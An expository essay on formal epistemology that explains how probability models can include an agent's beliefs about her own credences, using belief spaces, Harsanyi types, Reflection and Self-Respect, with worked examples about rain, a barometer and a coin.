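# Including an agent's own beliefs among the possibilities of a probability model

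## Probability models and the place of the believer in them

Formal epistemology uses mathematics to study rational belief, and its standard tool is the probability model. To build one, a theorist lists the possibilities a person must consider and divides a total probability of 1 among them, giving more to those the person finds more likely. Decision theorists use these models to study choice under uncertainty, and game theorists use them to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The possibilities usually concern matters outside the person's mind, such as tomorrow's weather or the cause of a patient's cough, and the person's opinions about these matters appear in the model only as probabilities.

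But people also have opinions about their own opinions. A juror may wonder how sure she is that the defendant is guilty, and a forecaster may expect to be surer tomorrow than she is today. A model whose possibilities concern only the outside world cannot represent these thoughts. A small example shows why.

### Rain or no rain

Ann is wondering whether it will rain this afternoon. A model of her opinion needs two possibilities, rain and no rain, each of which is called a state. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. When only rain is relevant, a word or two is enough for a complete description.

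A proposition is the set of states in which it is true. Savage and the game theorists call it an event. Two states yield four sets. The set containing only the rain state is the proposition that it will rain, and the set containing only the other state is the proposition that it will not. The set of both states is true whatever happens, and the empty set is a contradiction. Logical operations become operations on sets. "Not" gives the states outside a set, "and" gives the states that two sets share, and "or" gives the states in at least one of two sets.

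A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Savage called this use of probability personalistic. It measures one individual's confidence, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the approach, identified the number with the rate at which a person would bet. Titelbaum writes in *Precise Credences* that philosophers now tend to regard betting as only one aspect of a credence, which he describes as a mental state linked to many kinds of behaviour and to other attitudes.

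List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, sets out the rules for a probability function. The function assigns a number to each member of an algebra, and to nothing else. An algebra is a collection of propositions, or sets of states, closed under "not", "and" and "or". The function assigns 1 to the set of all states, and where two propositions have no state in common, it assigns to their union the sum of their numbers. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.5, her credence in no rain must therefore also be 0.5. The rules do not limit what a state may describe; as List remarks, states could formally be anything, provided that exactly one of them obtains.

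Conditional probability needs something for Ann to find out, so let there be a barometer in her hall, which is either falling or steady. Each of the old states now splits in two, and Ann's credences might be these:

| | Barometer falling | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Rain" was a single state before and is now a set of two, with credence 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 as it had at the start. Ann's credence in rain on the supposition that the barometer is falling comes from the ratio formula. For any propositions A and B, where B has a credence above 0,

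c(A given B) = c(A and B) / c(B).

Ann's conditional credence in rain is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 given a falling barometer and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 given a steady one. The formula is undefined when B has credence 0. A person conditions on B when she learns B and adopts her earlier credences conditional on B as her new credences. If Ann conditions on the barometer falling, her credence in rain becomes 0.8. Two propositions are independent when the credence in both equals the product of their separate credences. Rain and a falling barometer are not independent, because the product is 0.25 and the credence in both is 0.4 in the table.

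An expectation is an average weighted by credence. It is the sum of a quantity's values in the different states, each multiplied by the credence in that state. If rain would bring 10 millimetres of water and no rain would bring none, Ann's expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 millimetres, although 5 millimetres falls in none of the states. The calculation needs a value in every state, so a quantity that some state leaves open has no expectation.

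### A statement without a set

Ann's credence in rain is 0.5. In the two-state model, she can also have a credence in the statement "my credence in rain is 0.5" only if there is a set of states in which that statement is true and outside which it is false. But the states describe only whether it rains, not how confident Ann was beforehand. The statement is therefore neither true nor false in either state, so Ann cannot have a credence in it in this model.

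Checking each of the four sets leads to the same conclusion. If the statement were the rain set, it would be equivalent to "it will rain", and Ann could not have credence 0.5 in rain before a dry afternoon. If it were the no-rain set, she could not have that credence before a wet one. The empty set would turn a true statement into a contradiction. The set of both states fits the fact that Ann's credence is 0.5 whatever the weather does, but nothing in the two states supports this choice over any other. Had her credence been 0.8, the same statement would have had to be the empty set, with the same two states in the model. The statement's content would therefore change with her opinions. The model would also stipulate that she is certain of the truth about her own credence, so it could not represent a person who is unsure or mistaken about how confident she is.

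The two-state model also has too few states to represent every credence Ann could have in rain. For every x between 0 and 1 there is a statement "my credence in rain is x", and no two of these can be true together. Two states allow at most two non-empty sets that do not overlap. Adding the barometer raises the limit to four, but this does not help, because none of the four states specifies Ann's confidence either.

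The two-state model assigns the value 0.5 to rain, but it does not include the proposition that the agent's credence in rain is 0.5. Titelbaum reports that most theorists take the number to belong to the attitude and not to the content of what the person believes. In support of this view, children seem able to be more or less confident of something before they have any concept of probability. The philosopher Sarah Moss does put the number into the content, but she also takes the objects of credence to be more complicated than simple propositions. On the majority view, having a credence of 0.5 in rain is different from having an opinion about that credence. The two-state model represents the credence completely but does not represent any opinion about it.

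The second also comes up outside philosophy. The statistician Savage conceded that his theory implies he could determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any degree of accuracy, when in fact he could do so only roughly.

A worldly proposition is about matters other than the agent's own credences, such as "it will rain" or "the barometer is falling". A credence proposition is about what the agent's credences are or will be. Whether a proposition is worldly or a credence proposition depends on which agent the theorist is modelling. For example, "Ann's credence in rain is 0.5" is a credence proposition for Ann and a worldly one for her neighbour Bob. Some statements combine both kinds, such as "it will rain, although my credence in rain is low".

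It also matters whether the proposition is about the agent's current or future credence. When Ann considers the proposition that her credence in rain is now 0.5, that credence and her credence in the proposition are both among her current opinions. When she considers the proposition that at noon her credence in rain will be 0.8, she has an opinion now about one she may hold later, and she can easily be unsure whether she will hold it.

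The model with the barometer offers a substitute for the proposition about Ann's credence at noon. Suppose that Ann will read the barometer correctly at noon and condition on what she reads. Then her credence in rain will be 0.8 if and only if the barometer is falling, so the set of falling-barometer states can stand in for the credence proposition. This substitute depends on assumptions about Ann that the states do not describe, and it fails if she may misread the dial or lose confidence for no reason. Even on these assumptions, the barometer offers no substitute for the proposition about her present credence, which is 0.5 whichever way the barometer points.

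### Why Savage left the believer out and others could not

Savage based his theory on separating the person from the world. The world is the object the person is concerned about, and Savage's examples include an egg, a dozen eggs and the temperature in Chicago. The person chooses among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Savage described consequences as "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world".

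In Savage's best-known illustration, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The two possible states are that the sixth egg is good or that it is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and the consequences range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet at all. The cook's confidence that the egg is good is not listed among the acts, states or consequences. Savage derived such personal probabilities from preferences among acts. He wanted to infer those preferences from decisions, and objected to relying on answers to introspective questions. The cook's beliefs about their own confidence therefore have little role in this kind of theory.

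Savage allowed larger worlds, however. To cover the case where the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage went from two states to four. He held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. The largest on his list is the whole history of the universe, which would presumably include the cook's opinions. He objected to using that one for every problem because it is vague, and he found modest worlds simpler to work with. In his terms, the world of rain and no rain is a small one that neglects the distinction between rainy afternoons on which Ann expected rain and those on which she did not.

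Game theorists could not neglect that distinction. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two competing sellers, neither of whom knows the other's costs and hence the other's payoffs. The first seller's decisions depend on what she believes about the second seller's payoffs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. They also depend on what she believes the second seller believes about her own payoffs, a second-order expectation. At the third order, she has a belief about what the second seller believes that she believes about his payoffs, so her own beliefs are part of what her belief is about. Harsanyi thought that this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

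Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, looked back on Harsanyi's problem and said that beliefs about beliefs need an event to describe them. Game theorists get such events from belief spaces, which are models where each state has its own probability function. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wanted a state to specify everything about which any player may be uncertain, including what each player does and "uncertainty about the uncertainty of other players".

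Aumann himself raised the objection that including a player's own decision in the state seems to deny that she is free to choose. He answered that the model takes the point of view of an outside observer, who does not know in advance what the players will choose. Each player must also take this point of view, even about her own information. Suppose Ann has seen the barometer falling and her credence is 0.8, while Bob knows that she looked but not what she saw. Bob must treat both 0.8 and 0.2 as possible values of her credence. To predict what Bob will do, Ann must therefore keep the states where her credence is 0.2 in the model, although she knows that none of them is the actual state.

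Philosophers studying self-doubt found the same need in cases without a second player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she has some reason to be less confident. Some philosophers approach such cases through conditional credences, asking what the doctor's credence in embolism should be, given that her credence in embolism is, say, 0.9. The ratio formula requires the condition to have a credence of its own, so "her credence in embolism is 0.9" must be a proposition in the model.

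Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, separates the credences a person has from the credences her evidence warrants. The doctor may know that her credence is 0.9 but be unsure whether it ought to be. To represent that doubt, a theorist needs sets of states for claims about her actual credence and for claims about the warranted one.

### Three questions

Credence propositions are clearly useful in game theory when several people must predict one another. It is less clear whether they belong in a model for a single agent who is uncertain about the weather. Savage's small worlds, which leave them out, may be the better choice for her, or they may omit something she needs to think about.

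If credence propositions do belong in the model, two claims about conditioning and expectation need an argument. When Ann reads the barometer and her credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the change in her credence is a new fact in addition to the reading. The first claim is that conditioning on the reading alone still gives the right result. The second is that her expected credence after the reading must equal her present one, as it does in the table, where 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

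Another question is whether a theorist may treat a person's opinions as independent of the world. For Ann, this would mean that her confidence in rain does not cause rain and, given her evidence, is no further sign of it. The assumption looks harmless for the weather, but it is harder to accept for a student whose confidence that she will pass an exam affects how well she does.

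## How a possibility can specify what the agent believes

Each state in a belief space specifies both the weather and what Ann believes about it, whereas the two-state model of rain specifies only the weather. Building a belief space takes little mathematics if the number of states is finite.

### A probability function in every state

The definition that Samet uses is more general than most. To build a belief space, a theorist supplies:

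1. a set of states, with an algebra of propositions over it;
2. a probability function on those propositions, called the prior;
3. a map t, which assigns to each state w a probability function t(w) on the same propositions.

Ann has a single prior, which gives her credences now. The function t(w) gives the credences she will have at noon if w is the actual state, so it may differ from state to state. Samet calls t(w) the agent's type at w, or her posterior.

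The theorist can first list the states as labels, then decide which sets of labels count as propositions, and then write down the numbers that t(w) assigns to those propositions for each label w. The list of labels doesn't depend on the numbers, so the construction isn't circular, even though t(w) is defined over sets of states that each have a function of their own.

Now let E be any proposition and p any number from 0 to 1. The proposition that Ann's credence in E is at least p is

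{w : t(w)(E) ≥ p},

the set of states whose function gives E a value of p or more. When p is 1, this is the proposition that she is certain of E. To get the proposition that her credence is exactly p, the theorist keeps only those states in the set where her credence in not-E is also at least 1 − p. All of these are ordinary sets of states, so the functions t(w) assign numbers to them too. Ann can therefore have a credence about her credence in E, and a credence about that, without any addition to the model.

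Even the two original states, rain and no rain, form a belief space once they have a map. Let t give rain the value 0.5 in both. The proposition that Ann's credence in rain is 0.5 is then the set of both states, and the proposition that it is 0.8 is the empty set. Without the map, a theorist would have no reason to choose these sets over any others. But two states are too few for Ann's confidence and the weather to vary independently. If t gives rain 0.8 in the rain state and 0.2 in the other, then "her credence in rain is 0.8" is the same set as "it will rain", so the model has no state in which she is confident of rain and the afternoon is dry.

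### Rain in four states

Four states are enough to separate Ann's belief about rain from whether it rains. At noon, her credence in rain that afternoon will be either 0.8 or 0.2, and with either credence the afternoon may be rainy or dry.

| State | Weather | Credence in rain at noon | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | rain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| b | no rain | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| c | rain | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| d | no rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |

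The third column fixes only one value of each function, the one for rain, but a complete function assigns a number to every state. Suppose that at noon Ann will be certain what her credence in rain is, and that her new credences will be her old ones conditional on that fact. In states a and b, the fact is the set {a, b}, which has prior 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for a and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for b, while c and d get 0. The same calculation for states c and d completes the map.

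| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(a) and t(b) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| t(c) and t(d) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Rain is the set {a, c}, so t(a) gives rain 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 and t(c) gives it 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, as the labels require. The proposition that Ann's noon credence in rain is at least 0.8 is {a, b}. Her prior in rain conditional on that proposition is

prior(rain and {a, b}) / prior({a, b}) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

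So her present credence, conditional on her having credence 0.8 at noon, is also 0.8. This is an instance of Reflection, the principle that your present credence in A, given that your later credence in A will be r, should be r.

The definition of a belief space does not guarantee the agreement. If the prior gave each of the four states 0.25 and the map stayed the same, Ann's credence in rain given {a, b} would be 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. She would be treating her own noon opinion as irrelevant to the weather. The definition also does not guarantee that she will be certain of her own credences. For example, t(a) and t(b) could assign 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 to the four states. Ann's credence in rain would still be 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, but her credence that it was 0.8 would be only 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9. Samet deliberately leaves both matters open, to find out later which assumptions about the prior and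 the map amount to ordinary Bayesian learning.

The prior has the same numbers as the earlier barometer table, but a noon credence of 0.8 replaces the falling barometer. Ann might reach 0.8 by looking at the sky, without being able to name anything she had learned. Samet's example of such a change is a short conversation that greatly alters one's opinion of a person's honesty without revealing any new fact about the person. A model that can describe changes of opinion only through the facts that cause them cannot represent this case.

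The theorist can also keep the barometer and add the credence to it, which makes it possible to represent a mistake. Suppose that Ann misreads the dial one time in ten, whatever the weather, and that at noon she will trust her reading completely. There are now eight states, with this prior:

| | Falling, credence 0.8 | Falling, credence 0.2 | Steady, credence 0.8 | Steady, credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
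| Rain | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

In the third column the barometer is steady and Ann is certain that it is falling. The map can represent this because t(w) may give the value 0 to w itself. Her prior probability of rain given a falling barometer is still 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But her prior probability of rain given that her noon credence will be 0.8 is (0.36 + 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.74, because she now allows for a misreading that she will ignore at noon. Her noon credence can be 0.8 when the barometer is not falling, and only a model with credence propositions can show the resulting difference between 0.8 and 0.74.

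### Why the map must be measurable

Samet puts one condition on t. For every proposition E and number p, the set of states w where t(w)(E) ≥ p must belong to the algebra. In other words, for each E, t(w)(E) is a measurable function of w.

With four states and all sixteen of their subsets in the algebra, every map is measurable. But if the theorist keeps states a to d and admits only four propositions (rain, no rain, the full set and the empty set), the map can still give rain 0.8 in a and b and 0.2 in c and d. The set {a, b} is then outside the algebra, so neither the prior nor any t(w) assigns it a probability, and Ann again has no credence about her credence. Measurability, the requirement that statements about credences be propositions of the model, excludes this combination of map and algebra.

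A theorist with finitely many states can always meet the condition by admitting every set of states to the algebra. With infinitely many states, this is often impossible. Suppose Ann's noon credence could be any number between 0 and 1, and the probability that it falls in an interval is the interval's length. The usual extension of length to more complicated sets, under which shifting a set never changes its size, cannot cover every set of numbers. The theorist must therefore leave some sets out of the algebra and check that none of them is a credence proposition.

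Samet also proves that the complete description of Ann's opinions at a state w is a proposition. This description is the set of all states with the same probability function as w, which in the four-state example is {a, b} for state a. In general, it is the set of states shared by all propositions of the form "her credence in E is at least p" that are true at w. There may be too many of these propositions to join with "and", since Samet's definition of an algebra allows this for an infinite sequence of propositions but no larger collection. The proof therefore uses only fractions for p and only a countable collection of propositions for E, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is enough because Samet assumes that such a collection generates the whole algebra, and two probability functions that agree on it agree everywhere.

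### Harsanyi's types and Gaifman's rediscovery

The function that varies with the state comes from Harsanyi, who used it to stop the regress of players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. Each player has a type, which is a probability distribution over the other players' types. Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, distinguishes two kinds of state. A state of nature specifies the basic facts the players are uncertain about, such as the rules of the game and the payoffs. A state of the world is associated with a state of nature and, for each player, a probability function over the states of the world. Ann's model has two states of nature, rain and no rain, and four states of the world.

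We can add Bob to the model without adding any states. He has the same prior credences as Ann, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and he keeps them at noon because he sees nothing, so his map assigns this same function to all four states. The two maps now determine the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, which need not be listed separately. In every state, Bob's credence in rain is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. His credence that Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 is also 0.5, because that is the probability he gives to {a, b}. Bob has this credence about Ann in all four states, so Ann is certain that he has it. Bob is certain that she is certain, and so on at every later level.

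For most of the paper Harsanyi also assumed that the players' distributions are consistent, meaning that they can all be derived by conditioning a single basic distribution. Ann's and Bob's are consistent, since hers come from conditioning the prior and his is the prior itself. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, later formally modeled the infinite hierarchies themselves. Samet took the name "belief space" from them and dropped their continuity conditions on the map.

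Philosophers reached the same construction in another way. In 1966 David Miller argued that the probability calculus is contradicted by the principle that the probability of E, given that the probability of E is r, is r. Karl Popper called this an "important and indeed brilliant discovery". Miller substituted "the probability of not-E" for r. The condition then becomes that E and not-E are equally probable, which is true only when each has probability 1/2, so the conditional probability of E must be 1/2. The principle requires it to equal the probability of not-E as well, so every proposition would have probability 1/2.

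The argument fails once the condition is a set of states. In a belief space, r is a fixed number, while t(w)(not-E) varies with w, so t(w)(not-E) cannot be substituted for r. The states where t(w)(E) equals t(w)(not-E) are those where t(w)(E) is 1/2. Given that set, the principle requires a credence of 1/2 in E, but it doesn't constrain the credence in not-E outside that set. As Samet remarks, the paradox seems to vanish in a rigorous model.

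*A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986) was the first discussion of such principles to offer a model of this kind. According to Samet, Gaifman arrived at Harsanyi's solution without knowing of it. Gaifman interpreted the model differently, with the prior belonging to an agent and the varying function to an expert whom the agent might consult. The mathematics can be interpreted in many such ways. David Lewis compared an agent's credences with objective chances, and Brian Skyrms and Joseph Halpern studied cases where the two probabilities are the same. In those cases, t(w) gives the agent's current credences. The proposition that Ann's credence in rain is now 0.5 then corresponds to a set of possibilities, and she may be certain or uncertain of it depending on the map.

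### Keeping the levels apart

A model can include propositions about a person's credences without requiring every probability function in it to assign them probabilities. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) starts with an algebra of worldly propositions and considers the probability functions π that a person might have on it. A credence proposition is a set of these functions. "My credence in rain is 0.8" is the set of all π with π(rain) = 0.8. The person's actual credence function P assigns probabilities to worldly propositions, credence propositions and all combinations of the two, while each π assigns probabilities only to worldly propositions.

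For Ann, a function π is fixed by one number, its value for rain. Pairing each kind of weather with the functions for 0.8 and 0.2 gives four combinations, and P can assign them the same 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 as before. The calculation of her credence in rain given a noon credence of 0.8 is unchanged. The two designs differ in whether Ann's noon beliefs can be about her own credence. Samet's t(a) gives {a, b} the value 1, so the belief space has a proposition that at noon Ann will be certain of her own credence. Spohn's function gives values only to rain and no rain, so his design cannot express what a juror is thinking when she wonders whether she will later doubt her own confidence.

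In exchange, Spohn avoids even the appearance of circularity and does not have to decide how well Ann will know her own opinions. One drawback is a small inaccuracy, which Spohn admits: the proposition "my later credence function is P" cannot be strictly true of any π, because P covers more than π does. It has to mean that π agrees with P about worldly matters.

Spohn accepts the principle that a person's credence in A, given that her present credence function is P, is P(A), where P is the function she in fact has. This is close to a truism if A is restricted to propositions about the world rather than her credences. Without that restriction, the principle requires her to be certain of her own credences. Let A be the proposition that her credence function is P. Her credence in A given A is 1, so P(A) must also be 1.

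Further results follow if a person is always certain of her current credences. If she expects her position to improve, Reflection requires her to agree now with whatever credence function she will have later. She is certain now of what her present function is, so she must still be certain of it later, which means that she will remember her old opinions perfectly. Spohn calls this suspiciously strong, but thinks one could defend it by counting any loss of memory as a change for the worse. He has a separate principle for such changes, under which a person who has forgotten something should defer to her earlier credences. Extended in the same way, this principle would make her earlier self certain in advance of exactly what her worse later opinions would be. Spohn rejects that as absurd and does not apply the principle to propositions about the person's present credences.

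### More credence functions than states

Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, notes the difficulty that there are more credence functions over a set of possibilities than possibilities in the set. If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, Ann could assign rain any credence from 0 to 1, and each number gives a different credence function.

Adding states does not obviously help. Suppose the theorist makes a new state for each combination of weather and x, Ann's credence in rain. Each possible credence in rain now has states that specify it. But a credence function over the new states also assigns credences to the values of x. Ann might be 0.7 confident that her credence in rain is 0.3 and 0.3 confident that it is 0.6, or divide her confidence in some other way. No state specifies how she divides it, because x is the only credence a state specifies. If the theorist adds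 states that do, the larger set has still more credence functions, which need states of their own.

This problem does not rule out belief spaces, because they do not require every function over the states to be the agent's function in one of them. The map assigns one function to each state, so it can never use more functions than there are states, and Ann's four states share just two. However, omitting functions also excludes possibilities. In the four-state model, the proposition that Ann's noon credence will be 0.5 is the empty set, so the model treats an ordinary possibility as a contradiction, and the theorist has in effect assumed that it will not happen.

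For game theorists, such omissions can change the analysis. Meier points to arguments by Robert Stalnaker and by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi about games in which players move in turn. Players reach the standard solution only if a player who sees a surprising move looks for beliefs that would make it reasonable. If the model lacks a type with those beliefs, the player cannot find that explanation. However, Mertens and Zamir show that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of the kind they study, which gives some support for using small models.

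An infinite model can represent opinions exactly instead of approximating them. Suppose first that Ann is always certain, and right, about her own credences. Let the states be all the combinations of weather and x, and let the function at a state with number x give x to the combination of rain with x, and 1 − x to the combination of no rain with x. Every possible opinion about the weather then occurs in some state. The model leaves out functions on which Ann is unsure of x. It also leaves out functions on which she is certain of one value of x but gives rain a different credence, and so is wrong about her own opinion. Under our assumption, she never has a function of either kind.

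Modeling several players, or an agent who may be unsure of her own credences, requires a more powerful construction, called a universal type space. Every other type space with the same players and states of nature can be mapped into it while preserving everyone's beliefs, so a theorist who works in it cannot have missed a type. Mertens and Zamir proved that such a space exists under fairly strong assumptions about the states of nature. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, among others, weakened the assumptions, and Aviad Heifetz and Samet then removed the need for any topology. In Brandenburger and Dekel's version for two players, each player's types correspond one to one with the probability functions over combinations of a state of nature and a type of the other player. If we treat both sets of types as belonging to a single agent, we get a belief space in which every probability function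 over the states is her function in some state.

Greaves's remark, which this seems to contradict, depends on what counts as a credence function. It is correct for any finite set of two or more states, and for an infinite set whose members one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it can fail for larger sets. In Samet's definition, a probability function's values on a countable collection of propositions determine the whole function, so there are no more functions than infinite sequences of real numbers. Set theory shows that there are no more of those sequences than real numbers, so a set of states as large as the real line can have a state for every function.

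The argument uses countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of propositions no two of which can be true together. Savage's axioms for rational preference imply only finite additivity, the rule for adding two propositions at a time. Meier found that whether a universal space still exists under this weaker rule depends on which sets are propositions. If the theorist fixes some infinite limit on how many propositions "and" may join at once, there is a universal space for that limit. No universal space exists if every set of states is a proposition and there are at least two players and two states of nature.

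The proof adapts an example by Heifetz and Samet about a player who may be sober or drunk. For any limit the theorist sets on the length of descriptions of the players' beliefs, two states match in every description within the limit but differ in some longer one. New types appear each time the limit rises, and no single space contains them all.

Counting alone gives a similar result for one agent who may be unsure of her own credences. If every subset of an infinite set of states is a proposition and credences need only be finitely additive, there are more credence functions than states. Greaves's inequality then holds for every set of states with at least two members, so any belief space under these conditions leaves out some opinions the agent could have.

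## Certainty about one's own present credences

A belief space can represent a person who is unsure how confident she is. Suppose from now on that t(w) gives Ann's present credences, instead of her credences at noon, if w is the actual state.

### What introspection requires

For any state w, let T(w) be the set of states in which Ann has exactly the credences she has in w. An introspective agent gives this set probability 1:

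t(w)(T(w)) = 1.

Ann is then certain of every credence she has, and she is right, because w always belongs to T(w). Samet proves that the condition holds exactly when, for every proposition E and number p, either Ann's credence in E is less than p or she is certain that it is at least p. A belief space meets Samet's requirement if the prior gives probability 1 to the states where the condition holds.

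The four-state rain model meets the certainty condition, since t(a) assigns 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 to T(a), which is {a, b}. The variant in which t(a) and t(b) assign 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 to the four states, in order, violates it, because Ann is only 0.9 sure that her credence in rain is 0.8.

### Two agents who do not know their own credences

In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe an agent who is certain of heads if a fair coin has landed heads, but whose credence in heads stays at 0.5 if it has landed tails.

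| Actual state | Credence in heads | Credence in tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two states have different credence functions, so T(tails) contains only the tails state. In that state, she gives T(tails) a credence of 0.5. She is 0.5 confident of heads and also 0.5 confident that she is certain of heads. She is unsure how the coin landed only if it landed tails, but she cannot use this to work out how it landed, because she does not know that she is unsure. In the heads state she is introspective, so introspection can hold in one state of a model and fail in another.

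Samet's example also has two states, which we can call rain and no rain. The agent's credence in rain is 1/3 if it is going to rain and 2/3 if it is not. In both states, she gives probability 1/3 to having the credences she actually has and 2/3 to having the others. Samet used the example to show that a sensible-looking prior does not guarantee introspection. A prior of 1/2 for rain equals the average of her possible credences, 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, but she is not introspective in either state.

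### Self-Respect

Self-Respect is the principle that your credence in A, given that your present credence in A is r, should be r:

c(A given c(A) = r) = r.

The name Self-Respect comes from Christensen (2007), who asks in *Epistemic Self-respect* whether rational people must respect their own credences in a way they need not respect other people's. Self-Respect follows from the probability rules together with introspection. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and she is certain that it is, supposing that it is 0.8 adds nothing to what she already believes, so her credence in rain conditional on that supposition is also 0.8. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Self-Respect does not follow from the probability rules alone, and it is not the tautology that if you have credence r in A then you have credence r in A.

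Both of the other agents violate Self-Respect. For the coin agent, "my credence in tails is 0.5" is true only in the tails state. If the coin has landed tails, her credence in tails given that proposition is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, but the principle requires 0.5. For Samet's agent, "my credence in rain is 1/3" is true in exactly the states where it will rain, so she is certain of rain given that her credence in it is 1/3, and certain that it will stay dry given that her credence in rain is 2/3.

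The Ann who is 0.9 sure of her own credence does better with rain, but not with the proposition that her credence in rain is 0.8. Her credence in rain, conditional on her credence in rain being 0.8, is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. Let A be the proposition that her credence in rain is 0.8, which is the set {a, b}. Her credence in A is 0.9 in exactly those two states, so "my credence in A is 0.9" is the same proposition as A. Her credence in A, conditional on that proposition, is therefore 1, not 0.9.

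Anyone who is unsure of her own credences faces the same difficulty. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, reports that Adam Elga showed this for a version of the principle that conditions on a whole credence function. The argument applies Spohn's reasoning to any function π that Ann thinks she may have. The proposition that her function is π has credence 1 given itself, so π must assign it 1. Every such function is therefore introspective.

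The ordinary version, which conditions on one credence at a time, has the same consequence if it holds for every proposition in every state. *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* (Samet 1997) and *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities* (Samet 2000) start from an assumption that looks weaker, namely that Ann's credence in A equals the average of the credences in A that she thinks she may have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The coin agent violates this assumption in the tails state, where her credence in heads is 0.5 and the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

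Dorst gives a simpler proof for finite models. Its earlier steps show that every state Ann thinks possible belongs to a group of states that all give positive probability to one another and none to any state outside the group. The last step shows that her credences are the same throughout each group. If her credence in A varied within a group, then in the state where it was highest she would be averaging that value with lower ones, so the average would fall below her credence. In each of these states she is certain of being in the group, so she is certain of her credences.

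Zollman and Dorst say the result requires introspection, but it requires only that Ann be certain she is introspective, and she could be wrong. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. In one state it is heads and Ann is certain of that state, and in another it is tails and she is certain of that one. In a third state, she gives 0.5 to each of the first two and nothing to the third. She still satisfies Self-Respect for every proposition in the third state, because given that her credence in heads is 1 she is certain of heads, and given that it is 0 she is certain of tails. But her actual credence in heads is 0.5, which she has ruled out. The exception disappears if she gives some probability to having the credences she actually has.

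### Suppositions with probability zero

Suppose Ann is introspective and her credence in rain is 0.5. She gives probability 0 to the supposition that her credence in rain is 0.7, so the ratio formula yields 0/0 for her credence in rain conditional on that supposition. She might still have an opinion about how likely rain is on that supposition, but the theorist would have to add that opinion to the model separately. For an introspective agent, Self-Respect is thus defined only for her actual credence in each proposition, and she satisfies it automatically.

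A different problem arises when, for all an agent knows, her credence could be any number in a continuous range. Suppose Ann has no idea how confident she is that it will rain, and her probability that her credence lies in a given interval is the interval's length. Every exact value then has probability 0, so the ratio formula is undefined for all of them, and she satisfies the exact form of Self-Respect whatever she thinks about rain.

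Conditioning on a range of values solves this second problem. The interval from 0.6 to 0.7 has probability 0.1, so Ann can condition on her credence in rain lying in that interval, and the natural requirement is that her conditional credence in rain lie there too. Samet notes that Skyrms conditions on exact probabilities and Gaifman and Halpern on lower and upper bounds. Samet uses two lower bounds, one on the probability of rain and one on the probability of no rain, which together define an interval. If Ann meets the requirement for ten intervals of length 0.1, her credence in rain can differ by at most 0.1 from the average of the credences she thinks she may have. As the intervals get shorter, this maximum difference shrinks to zero, so her credence in rain must be exactly the average, 0.5.

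Bounds on credences also give a short proof that covers infinite models, provided that Ann may condition on two bounds at once. Suppose she gives positive probability to both of these bounds holding together, where r is greater than 0. The first is that her credence in E is at least p, and the second is that she has a credence of at least r that her credence in E is less than p. By the principle, her credence that her credence in E is less than p, conditional on both bounds, must be at least r. But the first bound rules this out, so that conditional credence must be 0. She must therefore give probability 0 to both bounds holding.

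For the introspective agent, however, using bounds instead of exact values makes no difference. If her credence is 0.5, she gives probability 0 to its being between 0.6 and 0.7, just as she does to its being exactly 0.7.

### Bets about one's own credences

If rationality requires Self-Respect, then it nearly requires introspection too. But the coin agent could reply that this is a reason to doubt Self-Respect. Those who think she is irrational have tried to show that she will accept bets on which she is sure to lose.

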